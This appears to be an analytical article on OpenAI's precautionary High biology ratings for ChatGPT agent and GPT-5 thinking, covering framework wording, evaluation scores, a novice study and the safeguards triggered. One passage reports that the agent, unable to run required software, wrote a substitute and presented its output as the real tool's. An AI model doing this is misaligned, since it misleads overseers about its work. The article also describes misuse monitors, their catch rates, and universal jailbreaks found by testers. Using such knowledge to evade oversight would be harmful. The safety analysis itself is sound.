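# OpenAI's precautionary High rating for biological capability when a lack of capability cannot be shown

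## How OpenAI decides whether a model has High biological capability

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tests its most capable AI models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company commits not to release it without safeguards. This policy is called the Preparedness Framework. Its second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). Each area has two levels, High and, above it, Critical.

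In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out computer tasks for its user, as High in biology. In August it did the same with GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release. High roughly means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and both times OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Both ratings were precautionary designations, because OpenAI had not shown that either model met the definition. A designation is demonstrated when the developer judges that the evidence shows the model is past the threshold.

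### The wording of the threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors and this assistance "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The framework compares this assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

In this definition, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes most of the public. Press accounts have tended to use a lower threshold. For example, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, wrote of people with little or no scientific expertise. The difference matters when designing a test because biology students and complete beginners may get quite different amounts of help from the same model.

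"Counterfactual" means that the help must let the novice do more than they could have done without it. OpenAI froze the baseline at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so as public tools improve, a new model could cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to the help novices can already get from rival chatbots or other sources. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax the safeguards it requires of itself, on several conditions, if another developer releases a High system without comparable safeguards, but it does not change the capability threshold. The word "unlimited" makes the threshold harder to reach. The hypothetical novice of 2021 can search for as long as necessary, so a model that merely saves a few hours of searching would not obviously count.

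OpenAI does not define "meaningful". Suppose that 2 in 100 novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021 and that 4 in 100 could complete it with the model. The model would double the success rate, but 96 in 100 novices would still fail. The wording doesn't settle whether this is High, because it gives no number of novices, success rate or size of improvement. "Enables" suggests that the novice must actually be able to make the thing, while "meaningful" could describe much weaker help. OpenAI put no numbers on the help, though it did put numbers on the harm it wants to prevent, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

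High differs from Critical in that it concerns known threats. A model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, made the same distinction in June 2025, when Nolan reported him saying that the more immediate worry was the copying of things experts already know well. Chemical threats fall under the same definition, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category.

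A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company, and to apply security controls while it develops the model. A Critical rating requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A mistaken High rating therefore leads the company to apply safeguards it did not need and causes some inconvenience to legitimate users, but it does not stop the research.

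The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is itself loosely worded. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, found version 2 clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and concluded that the document was not much of a commitment. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, chiefly the one for cybersecurity. OpenAI similarly does not state how strong the evidence must be before it concludes that a model has or has not crossed the biology threshold.

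### From test results to a rating

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations" because staff can run them on every covered model. They measure proxies, such as how useful a model's information would be to someone attempting the task. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model "may" have reached the capability level. OpenAI then checks how reliable the automated results are through slower, more expensive studies called "deep dives". These can include expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model), evaluations by outside organisations and laboratory studies.

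Testers try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, to approximate what a capable adversary could extract. They use the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, usually called a helpful-only model. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testing should also include fine-tuning, because outsiders could then retrain the model themselves.

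The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own safety leaders. The group weighs the scores with other evidence, including evidence about how sound the tests were, to reach what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. Leadership means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

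Once it has the Capabilities Report, the group decides on next steps, and version 2 lists three:

- find that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend the corresponding safeguards;
- find that the model has not crossed it, which the group may do if the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds;
- recommend deep-dive research, if the group needs more evidence before it can make a recommendation.

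The list does not include treating a model as High without finding that it is High. The list is open-ended, because it is introduced with the words "These can include", so this omission does not make OpenAI's decisions of July and August 2025 a breach of its own policy. But it leaves out an ordinary case, in which the evidence is ambiguous, the deep dives have not settled the matter, and the company wants to release the product.

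A later passage in the document partly covers this case. If a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI will start work on safeguards even before a formal determination. This is weaker than what the company went on to do, because it does not require holding a release until the safeguards are ready, and it applies only when a model is likely to cross the threshold, rather than whenever OpenAI cannot rule that out. The rules for the Critical level are more cautious, applying extra safeguards both to models that have reached Critical and to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Version 2 has no such clause for High, and no procedure for removing a High rating.

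### Three states of evidence

A developer's evidence can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, show that it has not, or leave the question open. Developers prefer to be able to show that a model has not crossed the threshold, since they can then argue that it is safe enough to release, whatever its safeguards, because it lacks the dangerous capability. This is called an inability argument.

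It is hard to show that a model lacks High capability because, in version 2, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Prompting techniques and supporting software keep improving after release, so users may later get more out of a model than the testers did.

Let *c* be the most that a determined user could get out of the model, *s* what the testers got out of it, and *T* the level at which High begins, and suppose for simplicity that all three lie on one scale. The test result is a lower bound, so *s* ≤ *c*. If *s* ≥ *T*, then *c* ≥ *T* as well, and the model is High. If *s* < *T*, OpenAI can't tell from the test result alone whether the model is High, because *c* could be on either side of *T*. To conclude that the model falls short of High, OpenAI also needs an estimate *g* of the most that better elicitation could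 add, and *s* + *g* must be below *T*.

Version 2 contains no method for estimating *g*. The helpful-only model, the best settings and the supporting software are all meant to make *g* small, but nobody can observe techniques that do not exist yet. In one related case, when a model might deliberately underperform on tests, the document calls for OpenAI either to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to use "a conservative upper bound" on the results.

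A model that improves steadily will therefore pass through a band between "shown not crossed" and "shown crossed", where *s* is below *T* but *s* + *g* is not, and the evidence is undetermined. A company that treats every model in this band as High in effect lowers its working threshold from *T* to *T* − *g*. The less it knows about the limits of elicitation, the lower that threshold is.

A high test score does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold either. The threshold concerns novices making real threats, but the automated tests measure *s* only through proxies, such as answers to written questions. A model can do very well on these without anyone knowing whether a novice could turn the answers into successful laboratory work. The undetermined band is therefore wide on both sides of the threshold, and any model near the threshold will probably spend some time in it. The model's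 rating during that time depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### The practice in writing, and the state of the framework

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence of crossing. It published this policy on 28 May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) presented the policy as an application of its earlier Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation".

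The passage describes a precautionary designation and fits ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking, though it names no models. OpenAI gives it as an example of the safety margins it applies when deciding whether to accept a risk. OpenAI reports what it has done but does not promise to do it every time. It also does not explain how hard it must try to rule out a capability before saying that it cannot, or how remote a possibility must be to count as ruled out. Taken literally, an inability to rule something out could apply to almost any capable model, so the decision depends on a judgment of degree that the text leaves open.

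The same document repeats the caveat that test results are only a lower bound on a model's capability. It also says that some tests can help rule out a capability even though passing them does not establish it. Tests of this kind became important in OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings. The two statements are in some tension, because a poor result on a rule-out test is also only a lower bound. They are compatible if the result is so poor that no plausible improvement in elicitation would turn it into a pass.

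For biology, the new policy repeats the High wording almost word for word as "Tier 2" and adds examples. A Tier 2 model gives detailed, accurate information comparable to a conversation with an expert, and its troubleshooting works. Tier 1, the level below, already includes step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting of common failures. The tiers therefore differ in quality and reliability, and OpenAI again sets no numerical threshold between them.

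As of December 2026, version 2 is still the current Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and changing it only if needed. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a larger revision, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence that another forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had applied the same reasoning to Astra as the company had applied to biology, that it could not rule the capability out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead used the word "evolve", and described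 changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training. It did not mention the biology threshold.

By early December, OpenAI had not published a successor to version 2 of its framework. In a post of 1 September, it was still assessing Astra against version 2's definition of Critical. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training runs, which may or may not become part of the revision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that accompanied its November models, has separate sections for tests of High and of Critical biological capability. Both models in that release, Astra and Sol, are rated High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*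 (2026). OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it has not published a new version. The April 2025 wording on biology has therefore applied to every OpenAI model since ChatGPT agent.

### Spring 2025

When OpenAI published that wording, it still relied on the inability argument. It wrote in the framework's introduction that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. But in the same paragraph, it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

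The frontier model that month was o3, a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology, but not by a comfortable margin. In June 2025 Heidecke said that the company was "expecting some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, and OpenAI announced that it was stepping up its safety testing. Nolan reported that the concern was "novice uplift", meaning how much better a novice can do a task with a model than without it. (Nolan's article calls High the company's highest risk tier, but Critical is above it.) Heidecke also said that developers would need systems with "near perfection" in accuracy, and that a 99% success rate would not be enough.

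Heidecke's forecast is not evidence about any particular model, since he said only "some of the successors" and named none. But such a forecast does change how a developer interprets an inconclusive test. If OpenAI had expected the next model to be no better at biology than o3, ambiguous results would have been a weak reason to abandon the earlier rating. Because it expected the next model to be better, the same results would give little reassurance that the model was still below the High threshold.

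## ChatGPT agent, rated High after a series of small gains

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a month after Heidecke's forecast. The system belongs to the same family as o3 and combines two earlier products, deep research, which reads many web pages and writes a report, and Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, treated the launch as High in biology. OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High and that this one was an incremental improvement. Each recent gain might look minor in isolation, but OpenAI believed that "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold". It called the decision "a precautionary approach".

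### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than OpenAI states:

1. OpenAI's previous models were on the cusp of High.
2. ChatGPT agent is slightly more capable in biology than they were.
3. Gains that each look minor can together carry a model across the threshold.
4. No definitive evidence shows that ChatGPT agent has crossed it.
5. The evidence does not rule out that it has.
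6. While the question is open, wrongly withholding the rating is worse than wrongly giving it.
7. Further testing would not settle the question soon enough to be worth waiting for.
8. Therefore OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High.

Premises 1 to 4 come from the system card. The reader has to supply premises 5 to 7, and the conclusion doesn't follow without them. OpenAI writes only that small gains *can* carry a model across the threshold, so its stated premises show only that ChatGPT agent may be High. Taken alone, the lack of definitive evidence would be a reason to withhold the rating.

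OpenAI had come close to stating two of the missing premises a month earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It did not think it acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be, which implies a view about which error is worse. It also conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and wrote that it was putting safeguards in place while investing in laboratory studies of novices. In its May 2026 policy, OpenAI included the premise that the evidence leaves the question open, using the words "unable to rule out".

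### How much better the agent was

The tests are most directly relevant to the premise that ChatGPT agent was better at biology than its predecessors. Three of OpenAI's written tests have human scores for comparison.

| Test | Format | Human scores | ChatGPT agent | Compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions about problems in laboratory work | Average 40% | Above 40% | No gain |
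| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below 42% | Highest score |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only through practice or contacts | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Earlier models in the same range |

ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% in every category of another test, which grades long answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI had noted in April that this test was reaching saturation, so its results were of little use for comparing the two.

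None of the human scores is the threshold for High. Even GPT-4o, a much weaker model, beats the 40% human average on the virology test, and OpenAI never treated it as High. The ProtocolQA experts were 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. A model could score below their 42% and still know far more than a novice, so such a score does not show that its help would be useless.

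The test format may partly explain the lack of a gain in virology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) pointed out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the non-profit organisation that developed the test, made models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement from o1 to o3, and it could have hidden another in ChatGPT agent.

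SecureBio's testing of the agent gives some reason to doubt that. Eight of its staff worked with a helpful-only version and gave it 15 hard virology questions, chosen because o3 had answered each correctly in at most 3 of 10 attempts. The agent failed these questions, as o3 typically had. A ceiling effect can't explain this result, because the questions left plenty of room to improve.

The agent did better on questions whose answers were scattered across the scientific literature. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test covers expertise that only a few specialists have. On ten of its questions, ChatGPT agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had a 15% chance on every question, it would get four or more right in a single attempt about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation but still a plausible one. SecureBio had picked those ten questions because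 they depended on literature search and because o3 usually failed them, so the result doesn't measure the agent's overall lead. Scores on the full test still had a lot of room to rise. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's flagship of the following summer scored 68% on it, higher than any human expert tested.

In July 2025 SecureBio also gave the agent ten questions from each of two unpublished tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. During this testing the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3, but the poor elicitation makes both results nearly worthless as evidence of what the model could do. On a computer-based design task, the agent got a perfect score in almost every run. On another, it failed to run the required software,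 wrote its own substitute and presented the output as if it came from the real tool.

SecureBio concluded that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefit from gathering several sources, and was roughly at o3's level on other tasks. It thought the ability to gather several sources gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that a malicious actor would find useful. OpenAI used a weaker description, "incremental improvement".

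How much it counts toward High is less clear. The 2021 baseline already allows unlimited searching, so under the threshold's wording, the kind of help in which the agent most clearly improved counts least. A defender of the rating could answer that a novice often does not know what to search for or which of two conflicting papers to believe, and that unlimited searching would not fix this.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend 3 to 5 hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed about as well as a subject-matter expert on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting, but technical glitches and incomplete answers limited its performance on tasks that required it to act.

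The experts saw substantial potential for the model to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skill and critical judgment. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. But the experts thought the real threat came from a resourceful, persistent novice.

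The undergraduate in that example is very close to OpenAI's definition of a novice. So the experts were most doubtful about the people the threshold concerns, and most confident about people with more expertise. They also gave their opinions after a few hours of use, and no novice took part. Their opinions are reasonable evidence that the model could provide expert-level knowledge, but weak evidence of what a novice could do with it.

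### The novice study

OpenAI ran a study with novices but reported it among its tests of safeguards rather than its tests of capability. Experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background first tried out the method. A vendor then recruited contractors trained in engineering or sciences other than biology. Each participant took two one-hour quizzes on different biological threats, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. They took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and the other with search engines but no language model.

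On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. Between 33 and 48 people took each quiz under each condition. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that. Neither result was significant (p = 0.95 and p = 0.99).

The p-values are so close to 1 because the measured effect was well below 0.6, not just because the study was small. Reversing the test gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01 against an effect of 0.6 or more, which is decent evidence that the agent did not have a large effect on the scores. A smaller effect remains possible. On the quiz where the agent's users did better, the published averages and margins of error suggest that the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a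 gain of about 15.

The safeguards were almost certainly on during the novice study, although OpenAI does not say so when describing it. Participants used a pre-release version of the product's web interface. OpenAI describes such an interface, in its account of a separate red-teaming exercise, as including the model's safety training and early versions of the monitors around it. OpenAI also later calls the novice study a "safeguard test".

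For that reason, the study can't count against the High rating, which concerns what the model could do for a novice without safeguards. The participants also lacked the biological background that OpenAI's definition of a novice seems to assume, and they answered questions on paper rather than working in a laboratory. The study is ambiguous even as evidence about safeguards. Scores might have stayed flat because the safeguards blocked useful answers, or because the model added little to what a search engine provides. A third condition with the helpful-only model would have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

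### Small gains and the sorites paradox

OpenAI's claim that small gains add up is an answer to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and a single extra grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. It would follow that no quantity of sand is a heap. Applied to a series of AI models, each slightly better than the last, the reasoning is:

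- The earliest model is not High.
- If a model is not High, then a slightly better model is not High either.
- Therefore no model in the series is High, however long the series becomes.

The conclusion is absurd, because a long enough series would end with a model that could guide a novice through the entire task. OpenAI avoids this conclusion by rightly rejecting the claim that a slightly better model always keeps its predecessor's status. If the series starts below the threshold and ends above it, the models must have crossed it somewhere, even if every gain was small. Even philosophers who deny that vague terms have sharp boundaries would say that the series passes through borderline cases.

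A developer can make the same mistake in practice without stating the paradox. Suppose the threshold lies 10 points above the current model, and the company investigates only when a new model beats the previous one by at least 5 points. Four gains of 3 points would add up to 12, past the threshold, without triggering an investigation. Measuring each model against a fixed reference avoids this problem. OpenAI's definition already has such a reference, the tools of 2021, so the size of the gain over the previous model doesn't determine the rating.

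That much of OpenAI's reasoning is sound, but it shows only that some model in the series crosses the High threshold, not that ChatGPT agent is the first to do so. The same reasoning also works in reverse. If ChatGPT agent deserves the rating and o3 is only slightly weaker, then o3 seems to deserve it too, and so does the model slightly weaker than o3, and so on down to GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore needs a reason other than the small size of the steps to start the rating at a particular model.

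Uncertainty could determine when the rating changes. Even if the threshold were perfectly sharp, OpenAI would not know exactly where its models stood relative to it. Each gain makes it more probable that the latest model has crossed the threshold, and at some point that probability exceeds what the company will accept. The model at which this happens need not be much better than the one before, so changing the rating after a small gain would not be arbitrary. But the company would need some idea of the probability it accepts, or at least a test score that stands in for it. OpenAI gave neither for ChatGPT agent's biology rating. It also has not said how much help is "meaningful", so part of the difficulty is that the definition is vague, which further testing cannot fix.

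### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3

OpenAI had already written in its February 2025 system card for deep research that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future". It rated deep research Medium, the level below High in the earlier framework. In April, OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, and its Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High.

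Nearly every premise of the July argument therefore already held in April. The previous system had been on the cusp, capabilities were still rising, and OpenAI regarded its test results as lower bounds. OpenAI does not seem to have revised the earlier rating since. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper published that August, still described o3 as below High while noting that the company had treated ChatGPT agent as High.

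On ProtocolQA, the evidence for a High rating even looked slightly stronger when OpenAI rated o3 than when it rated ChatGPT agent. In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43%, one point above the median expert. By July, it had done more to correct for answers that models could find online, and o3's score had dropped. ChatGPT agent now had the highest score of the models, but all of them were below the median expert. If OpenAI had used that median as its threshold, it would have rated o3 High in April but not ChatGPT agent in July.

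The best capability-based argument for starting the High rating with ChatGPT agent is SecureBio's finding about gathering and combining sources. This ability was not entirely new, since deep research had been doing long web searches since February and OpenAI had also tested o3 with browsing. The agent added the ability to complete requests with many parts in a single interaction. Two virologists who spent about 10 hours testing it for SecureBio reported this improvement, and also found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models.

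The safeguards had also changed. In June OpenAI wrote that it had rolled out initial versions of its protections in current models such as o3, and had used the experience to improve its technical systems and its procedures for human review. A High rating would therefore have been much easier to comply with in July than in February. OpenAI does not give this as a reason for the rating, but a company can act on weaker evidence when caution becomes less burdensome, and this may explain the timing at least as well as the test scores do.

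On the published evidence, both o3 and ChatGPT agent belong in the undetermined band, with the agent somewhat closer to High. In April, OpenAI gave o3 the benefit of the doubt and did not rate it High, but in July it rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution. OpenAI's handling of the doubt seems to have changed more than the capability it measured.

### What the rating activated

Because of the rating, OpenAI could not release the agent until it had prepared an internal report on its safeguards and the Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Two automated monitors check all of the agent's traffic. The first, a fast classifier, picks out conversations about biology, and caught 96% of them in testing. The second, a reasoning model,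 then judges whether a reply would give dangerous help. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 84% of such content, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI also scans conversations to find and ban offending users, pays outside researchers who find ways around the safeguards, and protects the model's weights against theft. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which defeat the safeguards across many different requests, and OpenAI patched them.

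OpenAI had already deployed a biological monitor with o3 in April, although o3's rating did not require a safeguards report. With ChatGPT agent, the case for release depended on the safeguards for the first time, because OpenAI no longer claimed that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

### Reactions to the first High rating

Two OpenAI employees defended the decision in public, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025). Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, wrote that the company "can't say for sure" that the model enables a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He called the risk "very real". He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge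 and laboratory skills. An unprotected ChatGPT agent, he wrote, could narrow the gap in knowledge.

Barak's position is consistent, since a risk can be real while the harm remains unproven. But he names two barriers, and the evidence mainly concerns one, the scarcity of knowledge. His argument for safeguards would also have applied to o3, which OpenAI released with a monitor but without the High rating.

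Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also conceded that definitive evidence was missing and said that the company had activated the safeguards anyway. Such evidence is missing for weak models too, so its absence alone can't justify the rating. But OpenAI also had positive grounds for suspicion in the experts' assessments and in a series of models that it already considered close to the High threshold.

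Press reports did not always distinguish suspicion from proof. The headline of Nolan's article credited ChatGPT agent with "the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", although the article quoted OpenAI's caveat. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) opened more carefully, saying that the model "might" raise the risk.

Nikki Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for giving the rating "even without definitive evidence of risk". In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she recommended the approach to other developers. She also asked how well the safeguards would resist attempts to get around them and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user. Her praise depends on the answers, because a High rating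 protects nobody if the safeguards fail. OpenAI had found and patched attacks before release, but it acknowledged that users might discover others. Anthropic had already taken this approach in May, when it said that its Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities.

Zach Stein-Perlman had criticised the underlying evaluations before ChatGPT agent came out, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He objected that OpenAI never explained how it had concluded that o3 was only on the cusp of having dangerous capabilities, or what results would change its mind. On his reading, o3 matched or beat the experts on most of the tests, which suggested that it had such capabilities already and certainly did not rule them out.

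OpenAI could answer that o3 scored below the expert consensus on both ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test, and that written answers are a poor predictor of what a novice can achieve in a laboratory. These points weaken the inference that o3 was dangerous, but the complaint about missing explanations still applies. If the tests predict laboratory performance so poorly, they can't show that o3 was safe either.

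The July rating met part of his criticism, since OpenAI stopped arguing that its model was safe because it lacked the capability. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, thought OpenAI had published decent evidence that its protections against misuse through its own products were robust, though not a complete case for safety. He was more critical of its security against model theft, because OpenAI did not say which kinds of attackers it could keep out. OpenAI could reply that it keeps some details in an internal report, where attackers cannot use them. That may justify secrecy about the safeguards, but it is a weaker excuse for not explaining how test scores lead to a rating. Reed and colleagues found that neither OpenAI's report on o3 nor comparable reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave concrete conditions that would disprove their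 conclusions about capability. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI again named no biology result that would have led it to keep the model below High.

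## GPT-5 thinking and the later models that kept its rating

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The release included a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answered most questions in ChatGPT; a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 thinking, for harder problems; and smaller versions of both. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated GPT-5 thinking as High in biology and repeated, almost word for word, the caveat about missing evidence that OpenAI had attached to ChatGPT agent's rating.

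However, OpenAI's main reason for the rating was new. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 thinking "remains on the cusp" of High, and that it was giving the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might make the model more capable. Taken literally, "on the cusp" goes further than a lack of definitive evidence, because it means the model has not reached the threshold. OpenAI seems to have rated GPT-5 thinking High while thinking it was probably just below that level.

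### Scores about equal to o3's

OpenAI had justified ChatGPT agent's rating by its small gains over earlier models. It could hardly have made the same argument for GPT-5 thinking, o3's successor, which scored about the same in biology. ChatGPT agent still had the highest score on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to repair faulty laboratory procedures, but every model scored below the median expert. o3 was still the best on the tacit-knowledge test. For virology, OpenAI adopted SecureBio's harder, multiple-answer format, and all the models beat the expert baseline of 22.1%.

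OpenAI also introduced a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. For each one they wrote three questions about an experiment that fails because of a mistake, which the model has to find and correct. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. Twelve independent experts took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%.

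GPT-5 thinking scored the highest of any model, but only one percentage point above o3, a difference of one or two answers on a test of 156 questions. The threshold is also somewhat uncertain, since it depends on the scores of the best few among twelve people.

SecureBio ran each model ten times on its own written tests. These were its average scores:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | GPT-5 thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
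|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 37.7% | – | 22.6% |
| The same, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% | – |

GPT-5 thinking scored 4.6 points below o3 on the pathogen test and 3.5 points above it on World Class Biology. Both gaps are probably too large to be random variation across ten runs, but they point in opposite directions, so they don't show that either model is better at biology overall. Both models did far better than the human experts, who each answered questions tailored to them.

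The helpful-only scores are a reason for caution about elicitation. On the pathogen test, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 thinking scored almost 11 points below the ordinary version, and the gap for o3 was about 12 points in the same direction. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so the helpful-only versions had little to gain, and the extra training may have reduced their ability. The two versions of GPT-5 thinking also dated from different weeks in July. Scores differed more than twice as much between versions of the same model as between GPT-5 thinking and o3.

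SecureBio used the helpful-only version of GPT-5 thinking for its practical tasks because the ordinary version refused every prompt. On a computer-based design task, the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1, against 1.000 for the helpful-only o3. It led on a harder version of that task, 0.579 to 0.493. On a laboratory-automation task, it scored 0.15, while o3 and experienced humans both scored 0.22. The two models were nearly tied on a long design exercise, at 0.825 and 0.830. SecureBio's staff also questioned both models by hand and found them broadly similar.

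### Rating a model for the sake of its successors

OpenAI had not rated o3 High, so scores equal to o3's can't explain why it rated GPT-5 thinking High. The readiness argument can. With its missing premises filled in, it runs:

1. GPT-5 thinking is just below the High threshold.
2. OpenAI will probably update the model, and the updates may be more capable.
3. One of the updates may therefore cross the threshold, perhaps without any test showing it clearly.
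4. The safeguards for a High model take time to build, test and staff.
5. Having the safeguards too early is better than having them too late.
6. Therefore OpenAI treats GPT-5 thinking as High now.

OpenAI states the first two premises and the aim of being ready, and leaves the reader to supply the rest.

In the earlier notation, *s* is a model's measured ability, *g* is the most that better elicitation could add, and *T* is the threshold. A cautious developer treats the model as High if *s* + *g* ≥ *T*. Now let *d* be the most that updates could add before OpenAI next reviews the rating. The readiness argument applies if *s* + *g* + *d* ≥ *T*, which is easier to satisfy.

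Suppose OpenAI ran a large laboratory trial and established that GPT-5 thinking was slightly below High, and that better elicitation would not raise the result. The readiness argument for GPT-5 thinking would still hold, and the trial would confirm its first premise. The argument would fail only if the trial put the model so far below the threshold that no likely update could close the gap. The same slightly-below-High result for ChatGPT agent would have removed the stated reason for its rating, which was that the agent itself might already have crossed the threshold.

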